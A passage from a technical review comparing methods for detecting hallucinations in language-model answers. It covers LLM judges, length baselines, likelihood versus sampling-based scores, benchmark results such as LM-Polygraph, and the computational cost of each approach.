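### The human check on 200 answers

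Three volunteers marked 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions to validate the judge, and they agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.80). By their consensus, 74 per cent of the answers that the judge flagged as hallucinations were hallucinations, compared with 40 per cent of those flagged by the ROUGE overlap rule. The judge and ROUGE each caught 96 per cent of the hallucinations, so ROUGE's problem was false alarms, mostly on correct answers with extra words.

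Janiak and colleagues deliberately picked the 200 answers from cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, to study how ROUGE fails. The 40 per cent for ROUGE and the 74 per cent for the judge are therefore not estimates of how often each is right in ordinary use.

The description of how the answers were selected also can't be complete. If the two rules disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would catch each hallucination, and their shares would add up to 100 per cent. Each caught 96 per cent, so the sample must have included many answers on which they agreed. The check by Santilli and colleagues is better evidence about the rules, because it used more than twice as many answers, drawn at random from three datasets.

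### Why the two studies disagree about length

Both studies agree that overlap labels exaggerate the value of length, but they disagree about how well length works when a judge marks the answers. Length ranked last for Santilli and colleagues but stayed competitive for Janiak and colleagues. An AUROC of 0.64 with balanced classes corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.24, while Santilli and colleagues found a correlation of about zero, so the results still differ when compared on the same scale.

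| | Santilli and colleagues | Janiak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One brief but complete sentence | As brief as possible, with no examples or five |
| Typical answers | Sentences, nearly all under 250 characters | Short phrases mixed with longer replies, some over 100 tokens |
| Models | Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B (two versions) | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B |
| SQuAD passages in the prompt | Yes | No |
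| Judge | Qwen2.5 72B and AlignScore | GPT-4o mini |
| Refusals | No separate category | Counted as hallucinations |

The prompt seems the most likely explanation. If a model has to write one sentence, its answers all have a similar form, and length mostly reflects how the question is worded. If it may answer in a word, a long reply often means it is adding context, hedging or declining to answer, which it does more often when it doesn't know the answer. Janiak and colleagues also suggest that a model that starts with an error goes on to elaborate on it.

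Refusals add to the effect. With five examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 Natural Questions, and these refusals made up about 27 per cent of the answers the judge marked wrong. A refusal is usually a full sentence, while a right answer in that format is a word or two, so length separates the two easily. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused only 117 of the same questions and length still had an AUROC of 0.664.

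The choice of models probably matters less, since both studies include the newer version of Mistral 7B. But Santilli and colleagues report averages over models, so we can't compare that model's results directly.

Newer work finds that the link between length and errors varies widely. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested a confidence score taken from the first token of short answers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score's correlation with answer length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models. It almost disappeared after controlling for correctness, because wrong answers were both longer and less confident. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.17 remained for two of the three models.

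Length predicts errors much better in free-form text than in short question answering. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tested vision-language models on chest X-rays, length alone had an AUROC of 0.78. A classifier that also used three other features scored only 0.015 higher than one that used only length. Length is predictive partly because longer text has more chances to contain an error. If each sentence has a 5 per cent chance of containing an error, a ten-sentence report has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one. In short question answering, extra words normally change the label only if they contradict the answer.

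Length therefore seems worth including as a baseline in every comparison, since it takes no computation and its strength is hard to guess in advance. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) also controls for length. Its task is spotting unclear images, where length alone reached 0.87 with one model, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The benchmark computes each sampling-based score's AUROC on pairs of answers with identical length, and again after subtracting the trend with length, then keeps the lower figure. This test can be too strict for detecting wrong answers, because where models give longer answers when they are wrong, length carries information that a detector may legitimately use.

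### How far to trust an LLM judge

LLM judges have biases too. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), an external LLM judge's errors had a correlation of 0.17 with the length of the text it was checking. That judge was detecting hallucinations without reference answers, which make labelling easier, so the correlation is probably no higher when judges mark question answering with references. Even a judge that is less dependent on length can still be affected by it.

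Santilli and colleagues worry more about using the same model to group the samples for semantic entropy and to mark the answers, because its mistakes in the two tasks may coincide and raise the measured AUROC. They expect the effect to be small because such mistakes are rare. Stated confidence could have a similar problem, since the style or vocabulary of an answer may influence the judge and also reflect how confident the model was.

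The choice of judge has mattered little where researchers have checked it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compared labels from two judge models. On one dataset, the judges marked different numbers of answers as hallucinations, but the results for the detectors hardly changed. We would expect this if most of the disagreements were unrelated to the detectors' scores. Averaging over several judges gives some further protection, including against researchers who pick the label that favours their own method.

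Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task. The check matters most on datasets where the model is nearly always right. If 95 per cent of the answers are right and the judge mislabels a random 10 per cent of all answers, about two thirds of the answers it marks wrong are right.

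## Whether one ranking holds across models, datasets and tasks

Most of the experiments described so far compare a few detectors on a few question sets, using different models, prompts and grading rules. When two experiments disagree, it is hard to tell whether the detectors or the conditions caused the difference. Three benchmark studies each tested at least 14 detection scores under one protocol on several kinds of task, so they can show whether the ranking changes when only the model or the task changes.

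### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 scores on two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. The tasks were conversational questions about a passage (CoQA), trivia (TriviaQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), translation into English from French and German, and one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSum).

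Their metric, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), works with graded quality as well as with right-or-wrong labels. It discards the most uncertain outputs step by step, averages the quality of what is left, and places that average between the results of a random score and an ideal one:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose three of four answers are right, and a score ranks the wrong one as second most uncertain. If we discard answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, the accuracy of the rest is 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1, which averages 0.85. An ideal score would average 0.94 and a random one 0.75, so the PRR is 0.56. A negative PRR means the score ranks answers worse than random.

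Some of the leading scores need a short introduction:

- DegMat is one minus the average similarity between sampled answers, usually judged by an entailment model. For the ten answers about Greece, with similarity 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, it is 0.54. This is an estimate of the chance that two fresh answers differ, the measure that follows from the Brier score.
- EigV, computed from the same similarities, is a continuous version of the number of distinct meanings, which is 3 for Greece.
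- SAR raises the probability of each sampled answer when other samples resemble it, and gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning.
- Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between samples.
- HUQ-MD combines token probabilities with the distance between the model's hidden state and the hidden states of training examples.
- Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) looks at the model's other likely choices for each token and ignores those that merely change the subject. If a model writes "born in 1921" with probability 0.3 for "1921", 0.1 for "1922" and 0.2 for "Vienna", CCP drops "Vienna", because being born there doesn't contradict the date. It scores the token at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

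These are PRRs for question answering, averaged over the two models. AlignScore graded CoQA and TriviaQA, and the other two datasets have exact answers.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| CCP | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| SAR | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
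| Lexical similarity (ROUGE-L) | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| DegMat (entailment) | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| P(True) | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

On average, the raw likelihood ties for first place with two methods that members of the same team helped to develop. But the ranking varies by dataset. DegMat scores about 0.05 higher than the likelihood on CoQA and TriviaQA, and about 0.1 lower on MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU answers are single letters, so the likelihood already gives the probability that sampling would estimate.

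Semantic entropy did poorly here partly because the benchmark used the version that weights each group of answers by raw likelihoods, which was the weakest of the three that Aichberger and colleagues tested.

Vashurin and colleagues also tested chat versions of the two models, and GPT-4o mini, using only the generated text. EigV had the highest mean PRR for each model, at 0.36 to 0.42. The share of samples that gave the most common answer was close behind, at 0.31 to 0.39. Stated confidence did worse than the sampling methods on CoQA and TriviaQA but better on MMLU for GPT-4o mini, where asking for several candidate answers in a second turn scored 0.44 and the best sampling method scored 0.32. These tests left out token likelihoods, so they can't show whether likelihood keeps its rank after instruction tuning.

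### Translation and summaries

Translations and summaries are longer than trivia answers, and on these tasks the sampling methods moved ahead. Vashurin and colleagues graded translations with both AlignScore and COMET, a model trained to rate translation quality, and summaries with both AlignScore and ROUGE-L. The figures are again PRRs averaged over the two base models:

| Score | Translation, COMET | Translation, AlignScore | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Summaries, AlignScore |
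|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Perplexity | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| SAR | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| DegMat (entailment) | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| DegMat (word overlap) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

For translation, the ranking depends on which metric is used to label the outputs. Raw likelihood beats DegMat by 0.08 with COMET labels and loses to it by 0.16 with AlignScore labels, although the translations and uncertainty scores are the same in both cases.

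DegMat takes its similarities from an entailment model, and AlignScore makes a similar kind of judgement, so the two may share errors. The last row is consistent with this, since replacing the entailment model with word overlap improves DegMat under COMET but removes most of its score under AlignScore. A more favourable explanation is that entailment models and AlignScore both detect errors of meaning that COMET misses. We can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

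Sequence likelihood did no better than guessing on summaries. The summaries' average AlignScore was only 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, on a scale from 0 to 1, so this test measures how well a detector finds a few passable summaries among many poor ones. A score that compares a summary's probability with and without the article reached 0.47 under ROUGE-L and 0.16 under AlignScore. Vashurin and colleagues are suspicious of the ROUGE-L label.

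They also pooled all seven datasets and sorted the outputs by length. The likelihood's PRR fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those over 210, while DegMat's stayed between 0.56 and 0.78. Pooling probably inflates this apparent advantage of sampling on long outputs. DegMat scored 0.78 on outputs of 139 to 210 characters, although its best result on any single dataset was 0.67 and it never passed 0.31 on translation or summaries under the same label. Outputs of those lengths include both translations, which get high AlignScore values, and summaries, which get very low ones. A detector can therefore score well at those lengths just by assigning more uncertainty to summaries.

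### Claims in four languages

For longer text, Vashurin and colleagues asked chat models for biographies of 100 famous people. GPT-4 split the biographies into claims and marked each one as supported or not. It agreed with human labels on 98 per cent of a small English sample and 89 per cent of the Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones. Sampling methods were excluded because a second biography may not mention the same claims. These are AUROCs for finding unsupported claims:

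| Language and model | Claims | Unsupported | Raw likelihood | P(True) | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | 2,499 | 21% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| English, Jais 13B | 1,100 | 17% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Jais 13B | 1,031 | 17% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 3,104 | 59% | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Chinese, Yi | 2,703 | 20% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

CCP had the most stable ranking in the benchmark, with the best or tied-for-best result in every row. It beat the likelihood by 0.09 on average, but it requires running an entailment model on the alternative tokens. P(True) was useless on the base models but beat the likelihood on the Russian and Chinese claims, so its value seems to depend heavily on how the model was trained.

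### Averaging over several judges

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the ranking of uncertainty scores depends on the correctness label. It ranks 14 scores, including G-NLL, which three of the paper's four authors developed. It tests open models from the Llama 3, Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5 and Falcon Mamba families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

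For question answering, they replaced the single LLM judge with a set of judges that combined six models, two prompts and two temperatures. They computed a detector's AUROC against each judge's labels and averaged the results. The judging for the whole study cost about 40 dollars.

With one judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many published gaps between methods. Averaging four judges halved it, as expected for independent draws, and adding judges beyond about ten brought little further benefit.

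That 0.04 applies to the score of one detector. The gap between two detectors' scores probably varies less, because a judge that makes many errors pulls both scores towards 0.5. Some of the judges were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which likely added to the spread.

Averaging AUROCs across judges doesn't undo the pull towards 0.5 from label errors either. It mainly protects against picking a judge whose labels happen to favour one method. If three judges each flipped a random 10 per cent of balanced labels, a true AUROC of 0.80 would still average 0.74, as in the earlier example. A majority vote of the three would mislabel only 2.8 per cent if their errors were independent, giving an AUROC of 0.78.

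Ielanskyi and colleagues added two benchmarks that need no judge. BigCodeBench uses unit tests to check Python code, and COLLIE uses a program to check whether a text meets constraints such as a required length. On COLLIE, most judges ranked the detectors quite differently from the exact check. Many different texts can meet the constraints, so a judge that compares each one with a single reference will reject good answers. Only the largest judges, with an adapted prompt, produced rankings close to those from the exact check.

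### Picking the label that suits a method

To show how much the choice of label can affect the ranking, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each score was among the top three on the question-answering datasets, once with the averaged judges and once with whichever label and threshold helped that score the most.

| Score | Top three, averaged judges | Top three, most favourable label |
|---|---|---|
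| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| SentenceSAR (SAR without token weights) | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| G-NLL | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Length of the answer | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Perplexity | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy, raw probabilities | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Predictive entropy, raw probabilities | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The figures in the middle column are all multiples of 1/16, which suggests 16 settings. G-NLL was in the top three in 6 of them with the averaged judges and in 11 with its best label, which put it ahead of normalized semantic entropy. The last column uses each score's own best label, so it isn't a ranking. It shows that a researcher who wanted G-NLL to come first, or the lowest token probability to look reasonably good, could probably find a label that gives that result.

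In the middle column, which is the fairer comparison, normalized semantic entropy ranks ahead of the team's own method. But 9 settings against 6 is weak evidence, because two equally good methods would often differ by three settings out of 16, and settings that share a dataset or a model aren't independent. Counting top-three places also treats a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1.

Another reason for caution is that the study's accuracies come from answers found by beam search, while G-NLL is the likelihood of the greedy answer. If the AUROCs use the same labels as the accuracies, G-NLL was sometimes computed for a different answer from the one the judges marked.

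### Does length normalization help or hurt?

Ielanskyi and colleagues write that length normalization was harmful in practically every setting except the detection of scrambled inputs. By their own table, "practically every setting" is too strong for semantic entropy. The normalized version was in the top three in 9 of the 16 settings and the raw version in 2, so the normalized version ranked higher in at least 7. The raw version could still have ranked higher in the other 9, so the table doesn't strictly contradict their claim.

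The claim does fit the likelihood of a single answer, since perplexity had 2 places and G-NLL had 6. Aichberger and colleagues found the same split earlier, with normalization improving the entropies but weakening the greedy likelihood. The general statement seems best read as being about single answers.

They also suggest that discrete semantic entropy, which counts the samples in each group, may do well because normalization is harmful. But normalized weights are closer to plain counts than raw weights are, so the success of counting is a reason to normalize when we group samples.

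In the LM-Polygraph results, normalizing predictive entropy left its mean PRR at about 0.35 on question answering and lowered it from 0.22 to 0.20 on translation and summaries. Normalization therefore does not always improve entropies, and its benefit may depend on how much the sampled answers differ in length.

### Ratings across tasks

To combine results from different tasks, Ielanskyi and colleagues borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Every detector starts at 1,000 points. Each step picks a model and dataset at random, then two detectors, and the one with the higher AUROC wins points from the other. After 100,000 steps the ratings settle. The rating difference predicts how often detector $A$ beats detector $B$:

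$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A detector that wins 60 per cent of its games against another is rated about 70 points higher, and a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss.

No single detector was best across question answering, code and constrained text. G-NLL and Eigenscore did well on code, where the outputs are longer, while P(True) did not stand out in any setting. Simple scores were generally more competitive outside question answering. Weighting tokens by their importance to the meaning made detection worse in most settings, which is evidence against the idea behind TokenSAR and similar methods.

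All the scores did poorly on base models, where a random control received a high rating. This is surprising because G-NLL had its clearest lead on base models in the earlier experiment by Aichberger and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference, since the earlier experiment used only short factual questions and arithmetic, whereas more than half of the base-model settings here are code or constrained text.

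Elo ratings, like counts of top-three places, show which methods did better but not by how much. They are a reasonable way to check whether the same method wins consistently, but a system designer also needs the AUROC gap to judge whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

### Small models and three very different tasks

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested detectors on two Qwen3 models, two Llama 3.2 models and DeepSeek-V3, using TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. For answers given without prior reasoning, they compared 16 scores on seven metrics. Averaged over all metrics and the four small models, DegMat and EigV ranked highest, followed by raw likelihood.

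That summary hides large reversals. These are AUROCs for three of the models:

| Dataset and model | Raw likelihood | Semantic entropy | DegMat | Stated confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
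| GSM8K, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 4B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| HumanEval, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3 4B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The ranking on TriviaQA depends on the model. Semantic entropy beats the likelihood by 0.15 with Llama 3.2 1B, but the likelihood wins by 0.09 with Qwen3 4B on the same questions and under the same protocol. The standard errors are below 0.01, too small for the choice of test questions to explain either result.

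Llama 3.2 3B gave the likelihood only 0.60, against 0.83 for SelfCheckGPT, so a larger model doesn't by itself rescue the likelihood.

The calibration figures offer a possible explanation. For the likelihood on TriviaQA, the calibration error and the Brier score were both 0.29 with Llama 1B and both 0.52 with Llama 3B, close to the share of right answers in each case. Both measures equal that share when nearly every answer gets a probability of zero. The Llama models probably wrote long answers, or kept writing after the answer, so the likelihood mostly measured the extra text. Perplexity was hardly better than the likelihood, at 0.63 and 0.61. If the extra text was the cause, asking for a short phrase might have changed the result.

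Stated confidence and P(True) are harder to compare with the other scores, because Ou and colleagues seem to have graded different answers for them. On GSM8K with Qwen3 1.7B, P(True) tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, yet its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.14, compared with about 0.02 for most other scores. A score that ranks answers at random gets an area roughly equal to the share of right answers, so the answers graded for P(True) are very unlikely to have had the same accuracy as those graded for most other scores.

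Only a few per cent of the answers on GSM8K are right, so the AUROCs there depend on a few dozen right answers and have standard errors of up to 0.05. The standard errors on HumanEval are mostly about as large.

Ou and colleagues also report an empirical scaling law, in which larger models get lower uncertainty scores. They base it on two sizes in each of two model families, which is weak evidence for a law. Lower uncertainty also doesn't mean better detection, since a model can become more confident in its errors.

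### The three benchmarks side by side

The table summarizes the main results. The gap is the best method's lead over the better of the raw and normalized likelihoods. Averages are simple means over models and datasets. The row for Ou and colleagues covers the nine combinations above.

| Benchmark and models | Task | Label | Metric | Raw likelihood | Normalized likelihood | Best method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
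| Vashurin and colleagues, two base models | Four question sets | AlignScore or exact match | PRR | 0.45 | 0.42 | CCP, 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Same | Translation | COMET | PRR | 0.40 | 0.39 | SAR, 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Same | Translation | AlignScore | PRR | 0.10 | 0.10 | DegMat, 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Same | Summaries | AlignScore | PRR | −0.02 | −0.07 | DegMat, 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Same, four chat models | Claims in biographies | GPT-4 | AUROC | 0.60 | 0.57 | CCP, 0.69 | 0.09 |
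| Ielanskyi and colleagues, four model families | Question answering | Averaged judges | Top-three places out of 16 | 6 | 2 | Normalized semantic entropy, 9 | 3 |
| Ou and colleagues, three small models | Trivia, mathematics, code | Reference answers, unit tests | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.59 | DegMat and EigV, 0.61 | 0.00 |

A PRR and an AUROC are on different scales, so the gaps are comparable only within a metric.

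On question answering, none of the average gaps is clearly larger than the noise. The reported margins on the PRRs are about 0.01, and the five best scores lie within 0.01 of one another. Differences on single datasets, such as DegMat's lead on TriviaQA and its deficit on MMLU, exceed those margins but cancel out in the average. An average over datasets therefore depends mostly on which ones it includes. The likelihood would have ranked first outright if there had been more multiple-choice questions, as would a sampling method if there had been more trivia.

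CCP's lead on claims is more reliable. CCP beat the likelihood by 0.08 or more in four of the five rows, and the reported error margins are between 0.01 and 0.04. The exception is Jais 13B in English, where the difference between 0.68 and 0.65 could easily be chance.

DegMat's lead on summaries is much larger than the reported margins of error, but those margins don't account for a poor choice of label or the very low quality of the summaries. For translation, switching from COMET to AlignScore affects the results more than any sampling error, so the data don't support a firm ranking.

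Raw likelihood did at least as well as its normalized version in every row of the table, which covers results from three teams, several languages and outputs ranging from single letters to summaries. The margin was usually small, between 0.01 and 0.05, and some individual results are exceptions, such as summaries graded with ROUGE-L and several of the Qwen3 tests. Still, a study that reports only perplexity as its likelihood baseline has probably used the slightly weaker form.

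## Whether the methods were compared at equal cost and with equal tuning

Length normalization is only one of the choices that affect how well a likelihood baseline works, and every other method has settings too. Researchers tend to put most of their effort into the method they are proposing, so an elaborate method can win a comparison because it was tuned and the baseline was not. A table of AUROCs also doesn't show how much more computation one method used than another.

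### What researchers can adjust

| Method | Setting | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Decoding of the scored answer | Use whatever answer the experiment grades |
| Likelihood | Length normalization | Test one form, often the normalized one |
| Likelihood | Short phrase or sentence, examples in the prompt | Fix one format for every method |
| Stated confidence | Wording of the request, scale | Use one prompt |
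| Sampling methods | Number of samples | Ten by convention |
| Sampling methods | Temperature | Usually 1, occasionally tuned |
| Sampling methods | Entailment model or similarity threshold | Choose after trying some examples |
| Probes | Layer | Nearly always tuned on held-out data |
| Probes | Training labels | Several hundred to several thousand graded answers |

Researchers tune a probe's layer most reliably, since a probe can't work without one. They also put some care into how they group sampled answers. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.75, a threshold based on an internal evaluation by native speakers. Few studies give the same attention to the prompt, though it can matter more for a simple score like perplexity than for semantic entropy. In Janiak and colleagues' tests,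 adding five examples to the prompt raised perplexity's average AUROC under the judge by 0.059 for Llama and 0.065 for Mistral, but raised semantic entropy's by only 0.013 and 0.020.

A poor setup can also make elaborate methods perform worse. The semantic entropy detector in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, weights each sample by its sequence likelihood. Unless the log-likelihoods have already been divided by length, this is the raw version, the weakest of the three that Aichberger and colleagues tested.

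### The cost of one question

If a question has 15 tokens and an answer has 10, the model processes 25 tokens to produce its greedy answer. G-NLL adds no tokens because the model has already computed the probabilities. Ten further samples add 100 tokens if the model processes the question only once.

Semantic entropy then has to group the samples. Testing all 45 pairs for entailment in both directions would take at most 90 checks, and the algorithm approaches this limit only when no two answers agree. When all ten agree, it compares each new answer with a single group, which takes 9 comparisons, or 18 checks. The ten answers about Greece would take 24 checks if the six Athens answers came first, then the three Paris answers, then Olympia.

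A language model does very roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. A check reads two answers, each with the question in front of it, so it covers about 50 tokens. These are the totals in trillions of multiplications, if an entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters does the checks:

| Step | Model with 8 billion parameters | Model with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer, including G-NLL | 0.2 | 1.8 |
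| Ten further samples | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| Checks if all samples agree | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Checks if all samples differ | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Semantic entropy therefore multiplies the computation by about 12 to 39 for the smaller model and by about 6 to 9 for the larger one. For a small model, the checks can take more computation than generating the samples. The ratios would be higher if a large language model did the checking, as GPT-3.5 mostly did for Farquhar and colleagues. A system that can spare this computation could instead answer with a larger model, which would probably make fewer errors.

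Waiting time depends on how much of the work runs in parallel. *CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) timed several detectors on one TriviaQA question with Llama 2 7B. SelfCheckGPT took about 10 seconds, and Azaria and Mitchell's probe took 0.3 milliseconds. The probe's time seems to cover only running the classifier, not generating the answer it reads or grading its training data.

### Getting the same result from fewer samples

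Taking fewer samples is the easiest way to reduce compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) replaces the usual estimate of semantic entropy with a Bayesian one. The usual estimate treats the sampled answers as if they were the whole distribution, so it is zero for a single answer or for two that agree.

The Bayesian estimate starts from a range of possible distributions over meanings and narrows it down. If there are $K$ possible meanings and $c_j$ samples had meaning $j$, the belief about the probabilities $b_1, \dots, b_K$ is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities:

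$$b \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha + c_1, \dots, \alpha + c_K)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the starting belief. If there are two possible meanings, $\alpha = 1$, and two samples agree, the expected entropy is 0.46 instead of 0.

The second step uses the likelihoods. A meaning must be at least as probable as all its distinct sampled wordings put together:

$$b_j \ge \sum_{s \in j} p(s \mid x)$$

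If the sampled wordings of "Athens" have a total probability of 0.9, the estimator rules out every distribution that gives Athens less than 0.9. In the example with two meanings, the entropy then can't exceed 0.33. The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so the method averages over several values of $K$, using frequencies from 200 training questions. It can also keep sampling until the remaining uncertainty about the entropy is small enough, which gives harder questions more samples. (The printed stopping rule has the inequality the wrong way round.)

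Ciosek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters on four datasets. They report that their method needs 59 per cent of the samples that Farquhar and colleagues used to reach the same AUROC. That is about six instead of ten, and six samples need at most 30 entailment checks instead of 90. These are simple averages over the 12 combinations of model and dataset:

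| Score | One sample | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.500 | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.500 | 0.685 | 0.765 |
| Bayesian semantic entropy | 0.703 | 0.749 | 0.781 |

The advantage is large with two samples and small with five. The two simple scores, P(True) and the likelihood baseline, don't use these samples, and they did badly. P(True) averaged 0.584 and was below 0.5 on all four datasets for Llama 2. The likelihood baseline averaged 0.637 and ranged from 0.583 to 0.698.

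The likelihood result is hard to reconcile with the first column of the table. With one sample, the Bayesian score depends only on that sample's likelihood, because the count is always one and the other inputs are the same for every question. The score is therefore essentially a transformed likelihood of one random answer, yet it beat the likelihood of the graded answer by 0.066. In the test by Aichberger and colleagues, by contrast, random answers gave much worse scores than greedy ones.

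Decoding probably doesn't explain the weak baseline. Ciosek and colleagues used an answer sampled at temperature 0.1, because the protocol they followed has no greedy answer. At that temperature, a token with probability 0.6 is chosen over one with probability 0.4 about 98 per cent of the time, so most answers would match the greedy one. Length normalization is a more likely cause. They describe the score only as a log-likelihood and don't say whether they divided it by length. They also labelled answers by word overlap, with an F1 threshold of 0.5. Those labels favour scores that fall with length, as the raw likelihood does, and may have inflated the one-sample result.

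They also found two bugs in the code by Farquhar and colleagues. DeBERTa occasionally put two identical answers in different groups, and the code left out the probability of the token that ends an answer. Suppose a model starts with "Athens" with probability 0.9, then either stops (0.7) or adds ", Greece" (0.3) and stops. The two answers should have probabilities of 0.63 and 0.27, but without the ending token, the first gets 0.9 and the total rises to 1.17. Likelihood baselines are sensitive to this bug because it makes a short answer look less likely to be a hallucination than it is.

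Sampling still beat the baseline in most settings, but the margin varied widely. With Mistral on TriviaQA, five samples and the Bayesian estimate gave 0.691, compared with 0.672 for the likelihood. On Natural Questions the gap was 0.085.

### Which likelihood recent papers compare against

G-NLL is also missing from several papers published in 2026. Kong and colleagues use perplexity on answers sampled at a temperature of 0.6. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean NLL per token, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) compares its method only with scores that need many samples.

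| Paper | Likelihood baseline | Decoding of the answer | G-NLL tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciosek and colleagues | Log-likelihood, possibly normalized | Temperature 0.1 | No |
| Kong and colleagues | Perplexity | Temperature 0.6 | No |
| Phillips and colleagues | Mean NLL per token | Temperature 0.1 | No |
| Li and colleagues | None | 20 samples | No |

Duan and colleagues did test G-NLL in 2026, and Nguyen, Gupta and Le tested the raw likelihood. But "sequence likelihood" in a results table may not mean the raw likelihood of the greedy answer.

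*CausalGaze* shows how far apart the two sides can be in tuning. Its detector is a neural network that treats the tokens of an answer as points in a graph, joined by the model's attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones. It uses gradients to weaken the connections that matter little for detection. Kong and colleagues trained it on 400 questions per dataset and tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on four datasets. These are simple averages of the 12 AUROCs:

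| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.566 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.659 |
| Probe of Azaria and Mitchell | 0.801 |
| HaluGNN, an earlier graph-based detector from the same group | 0.874 |
| CausalGaze | 0.890 |

The top three methods had training labels and the bottom two didn't, so part of the gap reflects the labels. Kong and colleagues ran each baseline with the settings from its original paper, but tried four sizes for one layer of their own network. The results for the size they chose are identical to their main Llama 2 results, so they apparently compared the sizes on the test questions. On HaluEval, the chosen size scored 0.928 and the other three scored between 0.817 and 0.899. HaluGNN scored 0.914, so the new method beat it with only one of the four sizes.

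Some baseline figures also look wrong. With Llama 2, perplexity, semantic entropy and Eigenscore each have the same AUROC on SciQ as on HaluEval, to four decimal places. The same is true of perplexity with Qwen2. This is much more likely to be a copying error than chance. The paper's "P(True)" also differs from the usual method, because the prompt asks the model to write a probability between 0 and 1.

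### Semantic entropy against NLL in selective prediction
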